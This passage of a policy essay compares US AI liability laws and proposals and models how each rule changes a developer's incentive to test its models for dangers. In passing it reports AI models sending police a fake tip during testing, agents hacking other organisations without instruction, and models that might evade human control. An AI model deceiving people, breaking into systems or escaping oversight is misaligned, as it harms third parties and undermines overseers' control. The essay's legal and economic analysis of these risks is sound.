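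New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. In the June text, as in SB 1047, the period began when a developer had facts that gave it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Hochul's office described the agreed version as giving companies 72 hours from "determining" that one had occurred, which could allow later reports. For example, a company whose software flags a probable theft of model weights has a reasonable belief that day, but if it investigates for three weeks, it might argue that it had not determined that a theft occurred until the investigation ended.

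### Chatbots and "foreseeable" harm

Bills about chatbots and children address much more common harms than SB 53 does, and they use almost every available standard for what a company must know.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, it has further duties, such as reminding the user to take breaks. This gives operators a reason not to ask users' ages, since finding out that a user is a minor would add to their duties. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

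The GUARD Act, a federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, avoids this problem by requiring companies to verify users' ages and forbidding them to offer AI companions to minors. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, a risk that it will draw minors into sexual conduct. This higher threshold is reasonable for a criminal offence, and it does less harm when companies must also verify ages.

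In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. He worried that it would amount to a ban on minors using such products. He was probably right, since a general-purpose model can produce nearly anything after enough prompting, and developers know this. Foreseeability works as a test in negligence law because a company need only take reasonable care against foreseeable harms. AB 1064 lacked that limit, so it came close to requiring perfection.

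Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, would combine a general duty of care with agency rules. Section 101 of the US Senate text would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care in design, development and operation to prevent harms to users. The duty covers harms that a reasonable person would agree the developer could have foreseen and to which its conduct contributed. The Federal Trade Commission would write rules on minimum safeguards. Those rules would matter more than the general standard, because developers would know before release what the agency expected, instead of learning from a jury years later what reasonable care required.

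The duty protects only users. It would have covered Adam Raine, but not the mother whom Stein-Erik Soelberg killed or the people who died in Tumbler Ridge. Section 101 gives victims no right to sue. The FTC would enforce it, and state attorneys general could seek damages for residents, though the draft authorises them to sue a "covered platform" without defining that term in this title or the general definitions. Existing law allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation of an FTC rule if the company knew, or the circumstances fairly implied it knew, that the rule forbade what it did. Because the test is knowledge of the rule rather than of the danger, a developer could not avoid a fine by failing to study its users.

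Title VI of the draft would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme. Title VII follows almost section by section the *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog for defence lawyers, that bill would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a product whose defective condition makes it unreasonably dangerous. Strict liability would apply even to a developer that had taken "all possible care", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A developer could also be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable risk it did not know about.

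Under the bill, the federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could all sue in federal court. In its summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee emphasises that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps, leaving companies free to innovate while giving them a reason to be careful. The bill would hold deployers responsible if they had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Drug & Device Law objects more specifically that Congress would be building a federal framework on findings that echo the chatbot lawsuits, although no court had yet held a company liable in one. That is a fair warning about the findings, but legislators need not wait for a verdict to decide who should be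 liable.

According to Barnes & Thornburg, Blackburn's draft would displace certain state AI laws while allowing states to provide stronger protections than it does. The law firm doubts that this would produce the promised single federal rulebook.

### The Senate talks

The most important negotiations in 2026 were between Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, Reuters, 11 September 2026) describes a "duty of care" for developers of the most capable models. The word "known" appears only in the headline. According to a Senate aide, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", which would include risks they had not yet found.

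If the final text did say "known", a court would have to decide whether the danger must be known to the field or to the developer. People in the field already know that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, so the first reading would extend the duty to nearly every danger anyone has written about. Under the narrower reading, the developer must know that its own model gives such help. Developers usually learn this from tests, so testing would usually trigger the duty, much as a video host loses its protection from copyright liability if it finds an obvious infringement and leaves it up.

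Other parts of the proposal would have reduced that problem. The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test their products, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The company would have had to prove its care on request, unlike a defendant in a negligence case, and a developer that had never looked for a danger would have had little evidence to offer. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

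The negotiators also wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, and one aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover those risks. Replacing these two disclosure laws with an enforceable federal duty of care might be worthwhile for the public, but it would be a bad exchange if "reasonable" care ended up meaning whatever the companies already did.

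By 29 September the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. President Trump had already suggested that existing powers were adequate and that he would not sign new rules. On the same day the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it violates no new statute, although the FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception.

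The government has nonetheless started to make demands after incidents. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and remedy the harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The statement, which followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, threatened unspecified consequences. It also left unclear whether the obligation begins when a company's software records an anomaly, when an engineer understands it or when a victim complains, a question that SB 53 and the RAISE Act at least try to settle.

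Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the election, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Democrats are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but Trump can still veto them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, one of several federal drafts. It would turn the strongest state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The audits, which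 SB 53 lacks, could reveal that a developer had ignored its own plan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also bar state laws for three years, and quotes a safety group saying it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In its statement *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a panel of House Democrats, refused to support the text.

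In July Representative Ted Lieu, a co-chair of that panel, introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's models hacked another organisation. Violations could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That is 20 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. In October Anthropic proposed a bill that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, roughly SB 53's threshold, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Most of the harm people have sued over falls below that threshold and would be left to the courts.

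### Making developers pay

The Trump administration says it would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Taken literally, this describes strict liability, which existing law mostly does not impose on developers. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own if they regard AI as socially useful, so victims will have to prove that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model.

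Agents expose a further gap because the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose agent broke into a system without anyone telling it to. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a person and "no one could be liable under current law". He was warning about particular cases, since ordinary negligence can still apply. California's AB 316 bars developers and users from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that courts may struggle with systems whose behaviour their makers could not foresee. A company can still offer other evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, so AB 316 does not change the underlying standard.

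At the end of September, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer's liability would depend on whether it had failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities, so a company that never measured those abilities would find it hard to show that its limits were reasonable. The sponsors argue that the bill would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal punishment for failing to set reasonable limits is severe when specialists still disagree about which limits work.

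On 7 October Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (announcement published by Targeted News Service). It would hold developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue. A business whose servers an agent had broken into would no longer have to find out what tests the developer had run. The developer could not use ignorance as a defence, and its test records would be of little use except to prevent further incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

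Neither proposal settles how to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer, the business that gave the agent its task. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Bloomberg that it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Making the developer pay first is defensible where an ordinary instruction led to a break-in, because the deployer could hardly have predicted it. It is less defensible if the deployer switched off the safeguards.

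The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a strict-liability bill written for states to copy, classifies frontier development as an "ultra-hazardous activity", the category into which courts put the storage of explosives. The bill's findings give the traditional reasons for that category: the activity carries a high risk of grave harm, and reasonable care cannot eliminate that risk. The findings also include that a few companies profit from frontier development, while victims and deployers cannot absorb or insure against a catastrophe. The bill would put Weil's argument into statute, so no court would have to be persuaded of it.

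According to the Future of Life Institute's one-page summary of the bill (2026), victims could sue individually or as a class, and a state attorney general could seek civil penalties. A developer could not force victims into private arbitration, make them waive their rights or use contracts to pass the cost to other companies. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury, which matters because some will learn late that a model was involved. The institute argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Ramakrishnan and Choi's replies to Weil apply here too. Strict liability also would not ensure that victims of a pandemic were paid, since no developer could cover the losses.

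### Protection in exchange for paperwork or certification

Some proposals would instead limit developers' liability. The best known is Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage.

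The bill works as a safe harbour, so no official enforces it and there is no fine. A developer that failed to publish would lose the protection and face ordinary tort law. A developer that published and was merely negligent would owe nothing. If it had skipped the test for the virus because the test was expensive, the victims would have to show recklessness by proving that it was aware of a serious risk, which would be harder without the test. They might be able to argue wilful blindness if somebody had cancelled the test for fear of the result, but not if the developer had only been careless.

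Oddly, the threshold also protects developers only once the damage becomes enormous. A developer whose negligence injured 99 people would face lawsuits from all of them, but might face none if it injured 100. OpenAI says such bills focus on the gravest risks while letting people and businesses have the technology. Supporters could add that no company can insure against a catastrophe and that publication is a real obligation, but SB 53 already requires publication without granting immunity. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and the bill's critics see it as a way for developers to avoid paying for disasters that developers themselves warn about. The critics of SB 3444 have the better argument, because even opponents of SB 1047 rarely proposed that a careless developer should owe less than it does now.

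Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the White House, proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise and oversee private bodies that set standards and certify developers who chose to join. The scheme would protect certified developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The victims of the weapon therefore could not sue a certified developer, but a company whose systems an agent broke into during an ordinary task still could, because no customer had misused the model.

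Ball thinks that tort law is a poor way to set technical standards, because juries would do it case by case and after the fact. A specialist body could revise its tests every few months. Whether a developer could benefit from not knowing about its model's dangerous abilities would depend on how thoroughly those tests required it to search for them. Competing bodies might attract clients by asking for less. The government could withdraw a lax body's authorisation, but it would need enough expertise to notice the problem, and a catastrophe might be the first sign. Victims would also lose their claims against a certified developer, even though they had no part in granting the certificate. A certificate that created only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence that the developer had concealed a test result, would keep most of the benefit.

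The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Text | What starts the duty or liability | Who enforces it | Penalty or remedy | Does ignorance help the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Training and release, with "reasonable care"; incident reports after knowledge or "reasonable belief" | Attorney general | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, mainly after harm | No, since failing to investigate counts against it |
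| SB 53 (California, in force) | Publication duties before harm; reports after "discovering" an incident | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Only with incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Publication duties before harm; reports within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly with incident reports |
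| SB 243 (California, in force) | Offering a companion chatbot; extra duties to users it "knows" are minors | Injured people | At least $1,000 per violation | Yes, about a user's age |
| Blackburn draft, section 101 | "Reasonably foreseeable" harm to users, with "reasonable care" | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC fines, damages, court orders | No, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Senate talks (stalled) | "Duty of care" against catastrophic risks; "known" in a headline only | Commerce secretary, with review in federal court | Blocked release; fines not settled | Unclear until the text defines "reasonable" |
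| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Defective product, negligent design or missing warning | Injured people and attorneys general | Damages | No |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by an agent without "reasonable" limits | Criminal and civil courts | Criminal and civil liability | Probably not |
| CLAIM Act (House draft) | Harm by an agent, whatever care the developer took | Injured third parties | Damages | No |
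| Future of Life Institute model bill | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Injured people and attorneys general | Damages and civil penalties | No |
| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | Critical harm caused "intentionally or recklessly", if the developer has published its reports | Courts, as a defence | Loss of protection | Yes, unless it amounts to recklessness |
| Ball's certification plan | Loss or lack of certification | Private bodies under government oversight | Exposure to suits over customer misuse | Depends on the tests the certifier requires |

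## How each rule changes the reason to look for risks

A developer has to decide whether to test for a danger before it knows what the test will find. Liability rules differ in how they treat developers who know about a danger and those who don't, so a developer may run a test under one rule and skip it under another. An example with invented figures shows how large the difference can be.

### One flaw and one test

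Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm to other people. A $5 million test always finds the flaw if it exists, and a $50 million fix would reduce the harm to $50 million. Applying the fix without testing makes no sense, because the developer would spend $50 million to prevent an expected $15 million of harm.

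If the developer doesn't test, the expected harm is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. If it does, the total cost is the price of the test plus a one-in-ten chance of paying for the fix and suffering the remaining harm:

5 + 0.1 × (50 + 50) = $15 million

Testing therefore saves $5 million on average, counting everyone's losses. Whether a self-interested developer tests depends on how much of those losses it has to bear.

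Under an actual-knowledge rule, the developer owes nothing for a flaw it doesn't know about. Testing has an expected cost of $10 million, made up of $5 million for the test and a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fix. The developer would bear that cost even if the law excused it from paying for the harm that remains after the fix, so it won't test. Heavier penalties for ignoring a known flaw would not change this, since the developer can avoid them by not testing.

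A statute that covered only "known" risks would have the same effect if courts took "known" to mean known to the developer rather than to the field.

Under negligence, a developer that tests and fixes its model has taken reasonable care, so it again pays $10 million. If it doesn't test, it faces expected damages of $20 million, but only if a court holds it liable for not testing. Testing therefore pays only if the chance of liability is above one half. That is hard to meet because victims must discover that a model was involved, sue, and win. If 60% of them discovered this and sued, and 70% of those won, the chance would be 42%, and the developer wouldn't test. If the court awarded only the $150 million of harm that the test and fix would have prevented, the chance would have to exceed two thirds for testing to pay.

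A rule that punishes only recklessness lowers the chance of liability further. If a claimant without test results can prove recklessness one time in ten, not looking for risks costs the developer $2 million, compared with $10 million for looking. The claimant would have a stronger case if the developer had written down its 10% estimate, so the rule also discourages developers from making such estimates.

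Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm whether or not it tests. Its costs are the same as society's, $15 million with the test and $20 million without, so it tests. But American juries can add punitive damages when a company knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. If the test records led juries to triple the damages for the harm that remains after the fix, testing would cost the developer 5 + 0.1 × (50 + 150) = $25 million, and it would stop testing. Any multiple above two would have the same effect.

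Strict liability also works less well when victims can't trace their injuries to the model. In this example, a developer under strict liability tests only if victims recover more than two thirds of their losses. Negligence can work better in such cases, because a developer that has taken care owes nothing for any harm that still occurs. If 60% of victims sued and nine tenths of them could prove carelessness, the developer would test under negligence but not under strict liability.

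Under a testing mandate, the developer complies if the expected fine (the chance of a fine times its size) is more than the $10 million cost of testing and fixing. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is too little to make a developer run this test. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for larger companies is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, so even a 4% chance of that fine would be enough.

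However, the law must also make the developer act on the result. A developer that had to test but owed nothing for the flaw would spend $5 million on the test and leave the flaw in place. The total cost would then be $25 million, which is worse than if nobody had tested. A knowledge rule becomes useful once testing is compulsory, because the test gives the developer the knowledge that obliges it to fix the model.

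| Rule | Developer's cost if it doesn't test | Developer's cost if it tests | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs counted, whoever pays | $20m | $15m | It should |
| Actual knowledge, or risks "known" to the developer | $0 | $10m | No |
| Recklessness only | $20m × chance of proving recklessness | $10m | Rarely |
| Negligence | $20m × chance of liability for not testing | $10m | If that chance is above one half |
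| Strict liability | $20m | $15m | Yes |
| Strict liability, with triple damages for a known flaw | $20m | $25m | No |
| Mandate to test and fix | Expected fine | $10m | If the expected fine is above $10m |

The example leaves out the customers a developer may lose because of a flaw. If the fix would also prevent three quarters of that loss, the developer would test even under the actual-knowledge rule once it stood to lose more than about $133 million in business. The example also leaves out the option of cancelling the release after a bad result. If cancelling would cost the developer less than $150 million, it would test even under strict liability with triple damages.

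Real tests also miss flaws, and a test that found this one less than half the time would not be worth $5 million to anyone. Above all, nobody knows that the chance is 10% or the harm $200 million. A developer unsure of both can easily persuade itself that the test isn't worthwhile, and a court will find it hard to say the developer was wrong. The figures also leave out the cost of delay, which may be far higher than the cost of the test for a developer racing its competitors.

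### What economists have found

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads a company to gather the right amount of information and then to take the right amount of care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his other main conclusion, that the effects of a negligence rule depend on its details. For example, it matters whether courts judge the decision to investigate or only the precautions.

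Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in the same year that negligence can even lead companies to investigate too much, because a company that meets the standard escapes all liability. If the test in the example cost $12 million, it would no longer be worth running, since the total cost would be $22 million with testing and $20 million without. But a developer that expected courts to hold it liable for any unfixed flaw would still run the test, paying $17 million to avoid paying $20 million. This result assumes that every victim sues and wins, so too little testing seems the more likely problem for frontier developers.

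The 1992 papers assume that companies care only about average costs and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and find that, with insurance available, tort law may not give companies enough reason to learn about their risks. In the example, a developer that doesn't test could buy full insurance for $20 million, if the insurer charged exactly the expected harm. A developer that tests has a 90% chance of paying $5 million and a 10% chance of paying $105 million for the test, the fix and insurance against the remaining harm. Testing costs less on average, but a cautious company might still prefer the certain $20 million. This matters more for a start-up than for a very large company, which can absorb a bad result. Insurers could restore some of the incentive by charging less to developers that test.

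*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a related problem with laws that require a company to publish what it finds. In the paper's model, a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company announces good news and withholds bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of its silence, because the company may not have investigated. If disclosure is compulsory, the company cannot hide bad news, so the investigation is worth less to it.

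Suppose publishing a clean result from the $5 million test would bring in $8 million in extra sales, and publishing a bad one would lose $30 million. Leaving aside liability and the fix, a developer that could hide a bad result would expect to gain 0.9 × 8 − 5 = $2.2 million by testing. One that had to publish every result would lose another 0.1 × 30 = $3 million on average, so testing would leave it $0.8 million worse off and it wouldn't test.

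Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that either system can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes the best use of the information companies already have, while voluntary disclosure can lead them to gather more. The same holds under negligence, but under strict liability the choice between them makes no difference because customers expect compensation whatever the risk.

A duty to disclose risks can discourage a developer from testing for them, because a warning may reduce sales. This effect would be stronger when the product injures its own customers, as a chatbot might, than when it injures others, such as a company whose systems are broken into by somebody else's agent. The deployer that bought the agent may care little about a published warning that the agent attacks third parties, so disclosure would reduce the developer's sales less and give it less reason to avoid the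 test. But the warning would also do less to protect the victims.

Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would clearly be desirable if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but regulators know too little to do so. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must check how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A list of compulsory AI tests could have similar gaps. For example, a developer might have to test whether its model gives instructions for making a known virus, but not whether it helps an expert design a new one. A different objection applies to SB 53's publication duty, which is that careful developers will have more bad news to publish.

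### Toxic products

A person who blames a chemical for her cancer usually has to prove that the chemical can cause that kind of cancer and that it caused hers. Proving the first requires scientific studies, and the manufacturer is often the party best able to pay for them. If it commissions none, a court cannot punish it for knowing about the risk, and the victim may have no proof of causation.

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) examined the perverse incentives this rule creates. The same year, the law professor Margaret Berger explained why a company may reasonably conclude that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose" (quoted in Ramakrishnan). As the title of her article indicates, she proposed eliminating the requirement to prove that a substance can cause the disease at all.

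The chemical industry of that period fits the theory. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the public could not find even the most basic safety facts for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. This doesn't prove that liability was the cause, since testing costs money and regulators often didn't demand it. Wagner (2004) also blames regulation, arguing that the law did not require companies to assess the harm they might cause and penalised those that did with more regulation. She adds that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

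Unlike a chemical company, a developer can make it harder to find out whether its product caused a harm, because it decides how to release its model. Ramakrishnan's example is a criminal who uses a model in a cyberattack. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may record the criminal's requests. If it publishes the weights, the victims will often be unable to prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Strict liability does nothing to offset this incentive, but under negligence the choice to publish may itself count as careless.

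Litigation can also reveal the evidence companies avoid. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira (2022) argue that negligence suits have an advantage over strict liability, because claimants who must prove fault search a company's files and publicise what they find. Studies cited by Ramakrishnan suggest that the resulting harm to a company's reputation deters it more than having to pay damages, and that private suits have helped prompt car recalls.

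Lawsuits against OpenAI support part of this argument. Adam Raine's parents allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to red-team GPT-4o before its release. A later complaint, over the murder-suicide involving Stein-Erik Soelberg, alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. These remain allegations, but without the lawsuits few outsiders would be asking how the release was approved.

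Ramakrishnan doubts that this justifies making every claimant prove fault. He thinks it is arguably wrong to impose extra cost and uncertainty on someone with a good claim to inform the public. He also expects claimants to search for evidence anyway, since punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. Companies also learn from each other's trials, which further weakens the information argument. If one developer loses a case because of an internal memo, its competitors may still investigate, but they will write less down.

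### Why the problem may be worse for AI

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary market pressure already gives companies a reason not to study their products' dangers, and the prospect of lawsuits strengthens that reason. A record of careful testing can prove reasonable care, but it can also give claimants evidence that the product caused the harm and that the company knew about the danger.

He thinks the problem is particularly serious for frontier AI. In the United States, agencies can demand tests, reports or recalls from makers of cars, chemicals and household goods, which partly offsets the incentive to stay ignorant. He sees no comparable American regime for AI. The EU has one but has barely begun to enforce it.

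Society also depends on a few companies for much of its knowledge of the dangers, because they employ most of the leading experts and control the newest models. Unlike a chemical sold in shops, a model that a developer uses only internally is unavailable for universities to study. Some of the worst dangers, such as models that evade human control, are also among the least understood. Ramakrishnan thinks that getting better information about such risks is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and finds it disturbing that tort law can hinder it.

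He does not think strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence of fault would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, as the triple-damages row in the table illustrates. Proof that a model caused the harm would also be more expensive for the developer than under negligence, because the developer could not escape liability by showing that it took care. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but they would lose a useful deterrent, since ordinary damages often fail to cover all the harm a company causes.

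### When the harm is larger than the company

The worked example assumes that the developer can pay for all the harm it causes. A company can lose no more than it owns, so beyond that point extra harm costs it nothing. Suppose the developer is worth $100 million. Without the test it would expect to lose 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. Testing would still cost $15 million, so the developer would no longer test, even under strict liability.

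Ramakrishnan uses an example with much larger numbers, in which a developer worth $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes to reduce a 2% risk of a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The expected losses in the table are calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss of its own assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
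| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2 billion | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, at a cost of $400 million including the remaining harm. Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic programme, because it would cost the developer $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

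Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because more care improves its chance of owing nothing. Negligence also lets a company's lawyers argue for good safety practices as protection against bankruptcy, which they could not do if care had no effect on liability. His figures support the incentive argument up to the advanced programme. If courts reliably excused a developer that adopted it, the developer would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But the comprehensive programme costs twice what the developer stands to lose with no programme at all, so damages alone could never make it worth buying.

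After a disaster, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may also take more risks than before, because it has little left to lose and hopes to earn enough to survive. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries that it might lead a frontier developer to race even faster to build more powerful systems. He acknowledges that a negligence rule weakens the effect, because the company might still win its case, and reckless behaviour while the case is pending could turn the jury against it.

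As Kierans and colleagues explain, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap makes quick payment more likely, but it does not reduce the damage an accident could do.

### What happened to companies that looked

Meta studied how its products affected young people, and the results became evidence against it. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In October 2023, a group of 33 states sued Meta in federal court over harm to young users and used its internal studies to argue that it had known about the harm.

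In September 2025, former Meta researchers told Congress that after the leak the company's lawyers had begun to screen, and sometimes block, research on children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta denied suppressing research. If the researchers are right, the company responded to the leak much as the theory predicts, although bad publicity probably influenced it as much as the fear of damages did. The states' suit still had a benefit that the theory can obscure, since the public learned of the findings only because the company had investigated.

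In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that its latest model behaved as the company intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

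Claimants can use the first figure to help show that OpenAI could foresee such conversations, and the second to help show that a safer model was feasible. But the people who sued had grounds to sue without them. Seven of the complaints that Ramakrishnan lists date from 6 November, ten days after OpenAI released the figures, and several of these allege that it had rushed the testing of GPT-4o the year before.

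OpenAI has also used its own test records as a defence. In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, quoted by Ramakrishnan, it said that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and pointed to its published safety scorecard. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it also relied on its logs to count how often ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests.

Kierans and colleagues think the benefits of such records outweigh the drawbacks. They argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers, and cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records could reduce nuclear operators' liability and help them get insurance and finance. They add that aviation's strict documentation rules have reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation.

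This is convincing where the developer finds a problem and can fix it, or finds none. The disincentive is strongest where the test finds a danger that is expensive to remove, because the company must then choose between a costly delay and a record that it released the model anyway. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers also work under regulators who make everybody keep records, so a careful company isn't at a disadvantage for keeping them. Formal rules are not always enough, however. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japanese officials and nuclear companies practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind procedures that looked compliant.

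### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make a developer pay extra damages if it harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, this would restore the incentive to test even where juries triple the damages for a known flaw. Testing then costs $25 million and not testing costs $20 million, so a surcharge of just over 25% on the $20 million would make testing less expensive. Under negligence with a 42% chance of liability, doubling the damages for a developer that hadn't tested would raise its expected cost from $8.4 million to $16.8 million, above the $10 million that testing costs.

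However, the surcharge multiplies existing liability, so it has no effect under a rule that exempts developers from liability for flaws they don't know about. It also depends on a victim who can identify the model and win in court, and it is worthless against a bankrupt company. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan therefore suggests making officers and directors personally liable if the developer had not hired independent investigators. The fear of losing their savings might influence their decisions beforehand, even though those savings could not compensate the victims of a pandemic. Legislators would have to stop insurance from removing that fear. According to research cited by Bajtelsmit and Thistle, outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets in only 13 cases in 25 years.

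Courts could also order the missing research. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability should force companies to investigate widespread harms they have deliberately avoided learning about. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court makes a defendant pay for studies of its product. This remedy could suit chatbots, which may harm many users gradually while the company is still operating, but it would come too late to prevent a single attack with a biological weapon.

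### Independent audits

Under a mandatory audit, the developer no longer decides alone whether to look for risks. Ramakrishnan ultimately favours this kind of rule over any adjustment of damages. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent firms or officials the power to check, before anyone is harmed, that developers do this competently.

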